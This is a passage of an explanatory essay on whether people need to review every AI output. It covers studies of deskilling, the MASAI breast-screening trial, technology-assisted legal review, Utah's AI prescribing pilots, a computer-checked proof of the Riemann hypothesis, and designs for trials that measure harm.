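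The gap was largest on questions about debugging (finding and fixing faults in code). Shen and Tamkin think this is because programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them themselves. Much of the work of reviewing AI-written code is also debugging, so people who learn with AI may be worse at checking it.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. Participants solved a series of fraction problems or answered reading questions, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of these and the others solved 74%, but the rules for excluding participants probably left more weak participants in the AI group.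 A second, larger experiment fixed this, and the gap shrank, with AI users solving 71% and the others 77%. In the reading experiment, AI users scored 76% and the others 89%.

People who had used the AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% for the others. In the reading experiment they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The difference in the second experiment was too small to be sure of. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder. If that effect lasts, a reviewer might still be able to work out a case but be less willing to.

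It is not known whether the effect lasts. The experiments took about 15 minutes, the test followed immediately, and participants earned nothing extra for right answers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that studies should test people without help, after a delay, and on both familiar and new kinds of problem. Neither trial included a delay. Both compared people who had just practised to people who had practised less, so they are better evidence that AI can displace practice than that it destroys established skill.

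### Is reading an answer as good as producing one?

People usually remember material better if they produce it than if they read it, a finding psychologists call the generation effect. Beginners can still learn a lot from reading worked solutions, especially if they explain each step to themselves. So whether review preserves skill probably depends on what the reviewer does while reading.

The results of both 2026 trials fit this. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. The groups had done equally well on an initial test, but participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for hints may have been more interested in the task.

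Four of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's study had the AI write all their code and pasted it in, and they averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had the AI write the code but then questioned it until they understood the code, and they averaged 86%. This is the most encouraging result for review, because both started from finished AI output, as a reviewer does, but it comes from only two people. Another four, who kept asking the AI to check or fix their code, averaged 24%.

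Airline pilots have supervised automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested how this had affected their ability to fly by hand in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. According to Inside Science, the researchers turned off the autopilot, then the display that tells pilots how to steer, and finally the rest of the automation, so that the crew had to keep track in their heads of where they were and where they should be going. Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even if they said they seldom practised. They did worse at mental tasks such as tracking their position without a map display.

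Reviewing a diagnosis or a contract is mostly mental work, so the skills it uses are probably closer to the ones that pilots lost. But Casner and colleagues also suggest that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots follow what the automation is doing. A pilot gets practice by working out the next turn before the autopilot makes it, but not by only watching for a warning light.

Full review of a reliable AI gives people little reason to work this hard, and often too little time. If the insurer's staff have two minutes for a draft that would take ten minutes to write from scratch, they can't reconstruct the whole decision. They will practise looking for obvious faults in drafts, which won't necessarily keep them able to decide a claim on their own.

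Developers' own accounts suggest that AI also changes the work around the main task. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers rated how often they did certain activities with and without AI. They reported writing original code and fixing bugs about as often either way. But they said that with AI they searched documentation less, talked through problems with colleagues less, reviewed fewer of their colleagues' changes and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. These are perceptions rather than measurements, but if they are right, a reviewer could write as much code as before and still lose much of the experience that makes review useful.

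None of these studies tested how well people work without AI after months of reviewing its finished output, compared with people who kept doing the work themselves and people who did neither. The claim that review preserves skill is therefore still a plausible guess.

### Practising without the AI

A more direct way to keep a skill is to use it, and airlines already try to do this. The crew of Air France flight 447 lost control over the Atlantic in 2009 after faulty speed readings caused the autopilot to disconnect. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* notes that investigators listed a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude among the contributing causes. Industry guidelines now recommend that pilots regularly practise manual flying. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recommends a similar policy for surgeons in training, with regular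 tests of what they can do without AI.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose scheduling periods of work or simulation with the AI switched off, and measuring performance with and without AI separately. They argue that losing practice at one part of a job is not harmful in itself, because doctors can attend more to other parts, such as making sure they have seen the whole bowel. It becomes unsafe if nobody preserves the abilities people need when the AI is missing or wrong.

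Scheduled practice can be much cheaper than full review. Suppose the insurer handles a million claims a year. Reviewing every draft at $3 each costs $3 million. Having staff decide 2% of claims from scratch, at ten minutes and $15 each, costs $300,000. With 20 staff, each would decide about 20 claims a week.

The practice also lowers accuracy if the staff's own decisions take effect. If staff are wrong 5% of the time and the AI 0.5%, they will make about 900 extra errors in those 20,000 claims, costing another $450,000 at $500 each. The insurer can avoid most of this by having staff decide first, then compare their answer with the AI's before anything takes effect. Staff would also get immediate feedback, and the insurer would learn how well they can work alone.

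This is harder in medicine, because a doctor can't easily repeat a colonoscopy to see what the AI would have found. If AI raises detection by 8.1 percentage points, about eight more patients in every 100 examined without it will leave with an undetected adenoma. In the later Polish data, the difference was only about three per 100. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors in the comparison groups had become used to AI. Simulators avoid this risk to patients, but Bainbridge pointed out that they can't reproduce faults nobody has anticipated.

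It isn't clear how much practice is enough. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021) describes this as an old problem for armed forces, whose members must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real. In the Polish study, the doctors worked without AI nearly half the time, and their detection rate still fell. If the cause was a habit of relying on the AI, extra unaided days might not help much unless someone measured the doctors' results and shared them with the doctors.

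### How both sides use deskilling

Defenders of review treat deskilling as a reason to keep people involved. The AAMC, which represents American medical schools, reports the view that being able to challenge an AI, and override it if necessary, will matter more for future doctors than knowing the most facts. Emanuel and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, arguing that AI's lead over doctors will probably widen because AI is improving while deskilling threatens their abilities.

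Suppose an AI diagnoses 95% of cases correctly, and that the accuracy of doctors who rely on it falls from 90% to 85% when they work alone. The AI's lead has doubled from five points to ten, although the AI has not improved. As Emanuel and colleagues would say, the hospital now has less reason to let these doctors overrule the AI. But if the AI is unavailable for 100 of every 10,000 patients, five more of them will get a wrong diagnosis than if the doctors had kept their skill.

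The defenders assume that someone will need the skill, that the kind of involvement they propose exercises it, and that no more efficient form of practice would do. The first assumption is reasonable, since even a very reliable system can fail or disappear, and somebody has to judge whether its replacement is any good. The second is weak because, if review is mostly approving correct answers, doctors can lose their skill while reviewing everything, and they would then catch a smaller share of errors.

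Emanuel and colleagues assume that doctors lose skill in the cognitive tasks they discuss, that the loss lasts, and that training won't reverse it. Their conclusion doesn't depend on this, because AI could pull ahead just by improving. The clinical evidence for deskilling comes mainly from one study of a visual search task, and the Norwegian results suggest that the effect may not persist. Even if AI's lead widened, doctors would not necessarily become more harmful reviewers. Those who know they are out of practice may defer to the AI more, which would reduce wrong overrides, so the danger would come from doctors who lose skill but remain confident.

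Letting AI work alone would give doctors even less practice than reviewing its output does. Emanuel accepts that hospitals will need doctors who can work without AI, so his position requires scheduled unaided work at least as much as the defenders' does.

### People with no skill to preserve

Review can't maintain a skill that a trainee has never had. Novices risk never learning the work, which some medical educators call never-skilling. The evidence on novices is also more mixed than the two 2026 trials suggest, because AI can teach as well as replace practice.

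In the Norwegian trial, seven less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of examinations before they had AI, 39.5% while they used it, and 36.3% after they lost it. Once Pedersen and colleagues had adjusted for differences between patients, the last rate was not clearly higher than the first. The final phase came about 17 months after the first, so the doctors might have been expected to improve somewhat from experience alone. The trial had no comparison group, so it can't show whether AI held them back, and three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase.

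Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later did better in independent work than doctors who trained conventionally, but their study was retrospective and compared only six doctors. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of five randomised trials, finds that trainees detect more adenomas with AI, but calls AI's effect on their later unaided work the priority question for future research.

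Most of the junior programmers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) described a similar trade-off, saying that learning through AI is faster but shallower. One called it "much more forgettable than what I'd learn if I made a mistake". They also ask senior colleagues fewer questions about how to write a piece of code, and mostly ask about the project's conventions, business rules and overall design. This saves the seniors time, but it may make it harder for them to see what a junior doesn't understand.

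The AI's design seems to matter. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier trial in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice lowered high-school students' later unaided scores, while a version built as a tutor did less harm. AAMC describes simpler guidance for medical students, which is to use their own brain first and check with the AI second.

A trainee who attempts the case first takes longer than either the AI or a reviewer, and an employer may not want to pay for work that an AI can already do better. The employer could save money by having AI do the junior work and juniors review it. But the juniors would then be checking for errors they had never learned to recognise, and the experienced reviewers who could teach them would eventually retire.

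## What has happened where full review was cut back?

The best-documented cutbacks have gone well, but some other check remained in each. In a large Swedish trial, a radiologist still read every mammogram. American lawyers stopped reading every document but sampled the ones a computer had discarded. When mathematicians accepted a proof too long to read, a program had checked every line.

### One reader instead of two

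In European breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish trial called MASAI tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. The AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and it marked suspicious areas. This reduced the reading workload by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). If every reading counts equally, mammograms in the AI group had about 1.12 readings each on average instead of two, so roughly 88% had only one reader.

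The trial's main measure was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and that are found before the next screening or within two years. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The trial was designed to show that the rate with AI was no more than 20% higher, and it narrowly did. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). That interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the "12% reduction" in ecancer's report could be chance.

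In absolute terms, there were 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives a range from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For every 100,000 women screened, a health service would save about 88,000 readings and could have anywhere from 70 fewer interval cancers to 28 more.

Screening with AI also had higher sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that were found at screening (80.5% against 73.8%). Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. Most of the gain in sensitivity came from finding more cancers at screening, 338 with AI and 262 without. With as many interval cancers as the other group (93 instead of 82), the AI group would still have had a sensitivity of 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have found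 in time, or that would never have caused harm. But the AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or of the more aggressive types (43 against 59). Kristina Lång, who led the trial, wants to follow the same women through later screening rounds, which should help show how much they benefited from earlier detection.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence for less review, but it didn't test having none. It removed a second human opinion, though a person still examined every case the AI had assessed, so in a strict sense full review never ended. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the results do not support replacing professionals, because at least one radiologist still has to read each mammogram.

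The trial also cut the number of readings and added the AI's marks to the images at the same time. Losing the second reader may have reduced accuracy, with the AI's marks more than making up for the loss. A clinic that cut readings without adding the marks might do worse. The radiologists were moderately to highly experienced, and all the sites used the same AI system and the same type of mammography machine.

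In breast screening, missed cancers usually come to light, so the researchers could count them in both groups after waiting two years. In most uses of AI, mistakes are less likely to surface. An insurer that stopped checking its AI's denials, for example, could learn much less in the same time, because many patients would never contest a wrong denial.

### Lawyers who stopped reading everything

Lawyers faced the same question more than a decade earlier. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents relevant to the other side's requests, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Traditionally, lawyers read them all. In computer-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses those labels to rank or classify the rest.

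Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared computer-assisted review with manual review in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). They used results from a government-run research competition in which teams searched emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. Across five search tasks, computer-assisted review found 77% of the relevant documents on average and manual review found 59%, a difference that could be chance. The methods differed more in false alarms, since 85% of the documents selected with computer assistance were relevant, compared with only 32% of those selected manually. With computer assistance, people had to read only 1.9% of the collection.

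The comparison favoured the software somewhat, because Grossman and Cormack chose the competition's strongest computer-assisted efforts, some of which Cormack's own team had produced. But manual review was a poor standard. In *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (2010), Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two new teams reread documents from an earlier case. Each team marked as relevant only about half of the documents the original reviewers had.

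Courts soon accepted computer-assisted review. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, became the first judge to approve it in a published opinion, in a case with about three million emails. In 2015 he wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that courts would allow it whenever the side producing the documents wanted to use it. A year later, in *Hyles v. New York City*, he refused to force it on a side that preferred another method. The law requires only a reasonable search, so the software didn't have to find every relevant document.

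Lawyers look for the software's mistakes by sampling the documents it discards. In *Da Silva Moore*, the plan was to read a random sample of about 2,400 discarded documents. Suppose (with invented numbers) that the software selects 20,000 relevant documents and discards a million others, and that 12 of the 2,400 sampled turn out to be relevant. About 5,000 of the discarded documents would then be relevant, so the software would have found about 80% of all the relevant documents. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 70% to 89%.

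This kind of sample can show that a search is good enough, but it won't find one decisive email among a million. That is usually acceptable in a lawsuit, partly because the other side has a strong interest in noticing gaps. Lawyers cut their reading most at the search stage, where an error does less harm, and commonly still read the selected documents before handing them over, to keep back confidential legal advice.

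### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has gone further than most places in planning to let AI act without a doctor's approval, although doctors have given up little of their review so far. The state's Office of AI Policy can suspend a rule for one company for a year at a time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. Its first medical pilot, with the company Doctronic, began in January 2026. Doctronic's AI questions patients who want to renew a prescription and decides whether to recommend the renewal. It covers 191 common drugs, and it can't change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

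In the pilot's first phase, a doctor must approve every renewal before it reaches the pharmacist. In the second, the AI may send renewals directly and doctors check afterwards, though accounts differ on how many they check. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, says they review every decision for the next 1,000 patients, while Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that they check 10% of cases. Seven months after the launch, the pilot was still in its first phase.

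The state has published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals too cautious. Out of every 1,000 requests, the doctors questioned about 65 recommended renewals and considered about 87 referrals too cautious.

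When the first doctor questioned a renewal, a second doctor reviewed it. Counting renewals that either doctor found appropriate raises agreement with the AI from 91% to 97%. This procedure could only raise the figure, because no second doctor rechecked the renewals that the first had approved. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic and were responding to the AI's recommendation, so automation bias may have increased their agreement. The state has started an independent evaluation. *Healthcare AI*, Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, which suggests that some of the disagreement is ordinary variation between doctors.

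Nobody had reported a serious safety incident after about three months, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. In analyses that Doctronic supplied, no reported disagreement between the AI and the doctors was rated worse than a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone could deliberately exploit, and the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. A doctor was approving every renewal, so the safety record reflects the AI and the doctor together.

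In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that every refill needs a fresh clinical assessment because a patient may have developed side effects or started taking another drug. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill. This answered the objection for the first phase but not for the second. The board's argument also depends on how carefully doctors assess ordinary refills, and the published results don't compare the pilot's refills with ordinary ones.

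The state has since tightened the pilot's rules. Doctronic could originally leave the first phase after 250 prescriptions in total, but each group of drugs must now reach 250 separately, according to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The change is sensible because a good overall record could hide a bad one for heart drugs. By the rule of three, 250 refills without a serious error would put the rate of serious errors for that group below about 1.2%.

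### Nolla Health's three stages

A second kind of pilot began on 5 October 2026, when Nolla Health started letting an AI issue new prescriptions for mild to moderate acne. The patient answers questions and scans their face, and the AI can choose only from a short list of creams and other topical drugs. It must refuse or refer patients who are under 18, are pregnant or have severe acne.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes the three stages of Nolla's program. In the first, two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. To move up a stage,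 Nolla needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before 28 December 2026.

The pilot therefore has no results yet on what happens when doctors see only a sample. Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Such tests can show whether the AI's choices match those of doctors, but not how real patients fare.

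If Nolla eventually treats 1,000 patients a month, no doctor will routinely see 900 of them. Patients can see their own skin, check in weekly and can message a physician at any time, so a useless cream should still be discovered. The remaining risk is an error that neither the patient nor the AI notices. For example, a dermatologist treating acne might spot a suspicious mole on the same cheek, which is the kind of contribution Wachter's doorman makes. A severe adverse event must be reported to regulators within 24 hours and returns the system to full review, but this works only if someone recognises and reports the harm.

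The state chose these tasks partly because mistakes in them do little harm. It says it is less willing to test the AI where errors would be more serious or harder to undo. Success with acne would therefore be good evidence of how the AI would do with other mild, visible conditions, but poor evidence of how it would do with chest pain.

Every prescription still goes out under a human physician's licence, even if no physician has read it. Patients can therefore hold someone responsible, and the company must also insure itself or buy malpractice cover. But in the last stage, the physician will be answerable for hundreds of decisions made without them, which comes close to Elish's moral crumple zone unless the company actually bears the cost.

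### Should an AI need a medical licence?

One way to resolve this is to license the AI itself. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that AI tools increasingly work like clinicians and need a common standard of readiness, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*, he says Utah has already crossed a threshold by "giving something that is not human a medical license". The Office of AI Policy disagrees, saying each of its agreements only adjusts how one rule applies to one product.

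The State of Utah lists licensing the AI among the long-term models it is considering. Under this model, the Food and Drug Administration would evaluate the AI's training, the AI would go through a "digital residency" under state monitoring, and the licensing division would keep the power to discipline it. A bill in Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI systems prescribe approved drugs where state law authorises them to, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*.

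The comparison with doctors has some merit. Supervisors check a new doctor closely and then gradually stop, and experienced doctors don't need a second signature on every prescription. Nolla's stages follow the same pattern. However, a company can replace its AI overnight, while a doctor changes little from one month to the next. The health-law scholar Michelle Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor wins approval for a tool and then changes it significantly with less scrutiny. A licence for AI would therefore have to work more like drug approval than a medical licence, covering a particular version for particular tasks and requiring new tests after each important change.

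### The proof that a computer checked

In mathematics, a computer has replaced line-by-line human review of a major result. The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of it found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. At ten seconds a line and 2,000 hours a year, a person would need more than 23 years to read it.

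Nobody had to read every line of the Lean proof to check it. Lean contains a small program, the kernel, that accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from definitions and results already established. The kernel applies the same test to every line, whether a mathematician or an AI wrote it. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it by computer, along with a shorter, 76,000-line version posted on 25 November. A person reading the shorter version at ten seconds a line would need about 211 hours.

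People still have to confirm that a formal statement means what it should, because the proof-checking kernel will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Under the Riemann hypothesis, every zero of the zeta function has a real part of exactly ½, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Suppose someone accidentally wrote a statement covering only zeros with a real part greater than 1. It would be true and easy to prove because there are no such zeros, but proving it would not show whether the hypothesis is true. Reviewers therefore have to read the statement and the definitions it depends on, and check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions. This takes expertise, but the statement is only a few lines long.

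The AI's error rate hardly matters here, because the kernel would reject the faulty proofs even if the AI produced a thousand of them before a valid one. In the cost formula, the catch rate for invalid steps is close to 100%, and each check uses almost no resources. The case is good evidence that people needn't read everything when a more reliable checker does, but it doesn't support using unchecked output.

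Few other fields could have such a checker, because it needs an exact definition of a correct answer and every relevant fact in a form that a computer can test. An insurer's software can check that a payment adds up and stays within the policy's limit. But insurers and doctors have no complete formal definition of "medically necessary", and the software can't examine the patient to see whether the file is right, so it could accept a wrong diagnosis that follows logically from a wrong blood test.

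Software is somewhere in between. A programmer can prove that a routine sorts any list correctly, because "sorted" is easy to define. Defining everything a hospital's booking system should do is much harder, so most teams rely on tests of selected cases and on people reading the code.

### Giving people and AI separate jobs

Where no such checker exists, an organisation can still change which cases people look at. Pranav Rajpurkar, a computer scientist at Harvard, helped run the chest X-ray experiment in which seeing an AI's estimates did not make radiologists more accurate on average. He and the cardiologist Eric Topol argue in *Beyond Assistance* (2025) that radiologists and AI should have separate roles instead of working on the same judgment.

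Rajpurkar and Topol describe several ways to divide work between AI and radiologists. The AI can collect the patient's history from the records before the radiologist interprets the scan, or the radiologist can interpret the scan first and leave the AI to write the report. The AI can also handle some cases alone while radiologists handle the others. MASAI used a cautious form of this last approach, in which the AI determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram but never cleared one by itself.

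What goes unreviewed depends on how the work is divided between the AI and the radiologist. If the AI collects the patient's history, nobody may notice that it left out an earlier cancer, unless the radiologist sees something on the scan that doesn't fit. If the AI writes the report, the radiologist can compare it with their own reading, which is easier than judging a diagnosis they haven't made. The greatest risk is in the cases the AI handles alone, because an error there may be noticed only when the patient gets worse.

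Suppose (with invented numbers) that an AI clears 40,000 chest X-rays a year and misses something important in one of every 1,000. If radiologists reread a random 5% of the cleared X-rays, they will find about two of the 40 misses. That helps show whether the system is getting worse, but it does nothing for the other 38 patients. A hospital could find more of them by linking the cleared X-rays to later diagnoses, as MASAI did with interval cancers, although by then some patients would have lost months of treatment.

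### Asking a second person only when the first disagrees with the AI

The other design keeps a person on every case but hides the AI's answer from them. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it a hybrid confirmation tree. The person and the AI each judge the case, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers tested the idea on ten existing data sets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. They combined the recorded answers of people who had worked without AI and compared the results with the answers of people who had received its advice. The tree was more accurate in all ten data sets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It has not yet shown the same benefit in a working clinic, where a tiebreaker might know that two earlier opinions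 conflict.

The tree's benefit came from cases where the AI was right and the first person was wrong. In those cases, people who saw the AI's advice switched to it only 34% of the time, while an independent tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree did worse when the AI was wrong and the first person was right. People who saw the AI's advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but tiebreakers rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, probably because the cases the AI got wrong were also hard for people.

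The tree does better than advice, but it doesn't clearly do better than the AI alone. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and the averages that Berger and colleagues report imply that the tree was right in about 77% as well. Whether adding people helps depends on how accurate they are. If everyone's errors are independent and there are only two possible answers, the formula in the paper implies that the tree beats the AI alone only when:

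p/(1−p) > ((1−a)/a)²

Here p is the AI error rate and a is the share of cases that a person gets right unaided. If people are right 90% of the time, the tree reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 1.2% of cases. In the invented clinic, where the AI is right 95% of the time and the doctors 90%, the tree would leave 19 wrong diagnoses per 1,000 patients, compared with 50 for the AI alone. If the AI were right 99.9% of the time, the tree would raise errors from one to about ten per 1,000, because two mistaken doctors would sometimes outvote a correct AI.

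It also doesn't save much work. The clinic's doctors would have to diagnose all 1,000 patients from scratch, and then 140 of them again to settle disagreements. In the ten data sets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tiebreaker. The design makes most sense where two experts already judge every case, as in breast screening, or where an organisation wants its staff to keep practising without AI. A hospital could have junior doctors give the first opinion and its best diagnosticians settle the disagreements. In the data, this arrangement greatly improved the results of weaker performers.

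Cases get no further review when the person and the AI agree. In the ten data sets, both were wrong in about 10% of all cases, and the design would not detect those errors. To find them, an organisation would have to send a random sample of agreed cases to another expert or wait for the outcomes.

The disagreements between the doctors and the AI give an early warning if the AI becomes less accurate. In the clinic, they would normally disagree on 14% of patients, but on 26% if the AI's accuracy fell from 95% to 80%. The clinic could see this increase in its records within days, without relying on any doctor to notice that the AI had got worse. It would get no warning if the doctors and the AI had learned the same outdated guideline, because they would keep agreeing.

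## What evidence would settle the dispute?

Only an experiment is likely to settle whether reviewing every AI output does any good, and it would have to be very large if the failures are rare. An organisation can review every output for years without finding out, because it often learns what happened after only some decisions, and its records can look the same whether the AI is excellent or the reviewers have stopped reading.

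### Why experience may not be enough

De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023), in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, model a doctor who supervises a machine that recommends for or against biopsies. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine is better than they are, and updates their opinion as biopsy results arrive. When the doctor sends a patient home without a biopsy, nobody finds out whether the machine was right, so the doctor learns nothing from the case.

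Suppose (with invented numbers) that one patient in ten has cancer. A machine that is better than the doctor would flag 90% of the cancers and 5% of the healthy patients, while a worse one would flag 80% and 10%. A correct flag is slightly more likely to come from the better machine, so the doctor's odds that the machine is better rise by an eighth with each one. A false alarm is twice as likely to come from the worse machine, so each one halves those odds. The doctor needs about six correct flags to offset one false alarm. If they follow the better machine for 1,000 patients, they will see 90 correct flags and 45 false alarms, and will stop believing it is better.

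Once the doctor has lost enough faith, they go back to relying on their own judgment and compare the results with what the machine had recommended. This comparison is fairer because it includes patients whom the machine would have sent home. The doctor's faith recovers, and they start following the machine again. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this cycle never ends if cases that need action are rare enough, here fewer than about one patient in four. When such cases are common, the doctor may become permanently convinced that the machine is better than they are, even when it is worse.

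The proof shows only that learning can fail. A clinic could also count the machine's flags to help tell which machine it has, since the better one flags 135 patients in 1,000 and the worse one 170. Some missed cancers also come to light later. Still, the model offers an explanation for overrides other than algorithm aversion. In ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, de Véricourt says that people who keep overruling a machine may not be learning how to use it, rather than distrusting machines in general.

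In the model, the doctor eventually learns the truth if they decide every case alone while someone records what the machine would have recommended. An organisation could do this before it adopts an AI. This would show whether the AI is better than its staff, but not whether the AI is better with their review or without it.

### What a low override rate can mean

Counting how often reviewers override an AI isn't enough to tell whether the AI is good or the reviewers are inattentive. Reviewers would make two overrides if an AI got two outputs in 1,000 wrong and they corrected both, but also if it got 50 wrong and they noticed only two, leaving 48 errors uncorrected. A fall in the number of overrides is just as hard to interpret, as with the radiologists who gradually rejected fewer of the AI's alarms.

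### A trial with three arms

A decisive trial would randomly assign cases to AI alone, sampled review or full review, and compare the resulting harm. The MASAI trial of breast screening is a good model because its two-year follow-up allowed time for missed cancers to appear. However, every group in that trial had a human reader.

Random assignment helps even when some outcomes stay hidden, such as what a detained defendant would have done if released. Suppose doctors order 200 biopsies for one group of 1,000 patients and find 60 cancers, while doctors with an AI's advice order 190 for another group of 1,000 and find 66. Nobody knows how many cancers were missed in either group. But if the patients were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, so the doctors with the AI's advice missed about six fewer, whatever the total was. They also ordered 16 fewer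 unnecessary biopsies.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use this reasoning to analyse the court trial in which a risk score would have done worse than the judges. Their method also let them assess a language model that played no part in the trial, and it too would have done worse. But without an AI-alone group, the method can give only a range for how the AI would have done, because an AI will sometimes choose differently from every person in the trial. Including an AI-alone group would narrow that range.

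A trial's result can depend on whether researchers randomise individual cases or whole reviewers. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials addressed how people change as they get used to an algorithm. Suppose that using an AI on every case eventually makes people 10 percentage points more likely to agree with it, and that the AI is right 95% of the time. By the paper's formula, a long trial that shows the AI's answer in a random half of cases would underestimate the AI's effect on accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, because people would become only 5 points more likely to agree with it.

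In a trial of review, giving each reviewer cases from more than one arm would probably make full review look better than it is, because a varied caseload would keep reviewers more alert than approving AI output all day. Each reviewer should therefore stay in one arm. If reviewers talk to each other or compete for the same hospital beds, researchers should assign whole sites to arms instead of individual reviewers.

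Reviewers should also have their usual number of cases and usual time for each. A trial that gives them ten minutes for a check that normally takes two would test a slower review than the organisation intends to pay for. The people who judge whether harm occurred shouldn't know which arm a case came from. They should also judge each override, because a reviewer who prevents ten errors and causes twelve will look useful if the trial counts only the errors prevented.

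### Why the trial has to measure harm

Measuring how complete the records are or how often experts approve of the diagnosis would be much cheaper. Researchers call these process measures, because they describe how people did the work instead of what happened to the patient. Ranji's main objection to the JAMA essay is its use of such measures. He argues that hospitals have spent decades trying to improve care by improving them, and have learned that patients don't always benefit.

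His example is a trial in Kenya, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 clinicians an AI assistant and left 51 without one, across 16 clinics. As a clinician filled in a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o read it and displayed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the clinician could ignore. Here the AI checked the clinician, the reverse of full review, but the same measurement problem arises.

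The records improved with the AI, as the odds that experts would rate the diagnosis and the treatment plan more favourably were about 70% higher. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of 39,849 visits in the same network of clinics, found that clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as rated by physicians. From these results alone, one would expect patients to be healthier.

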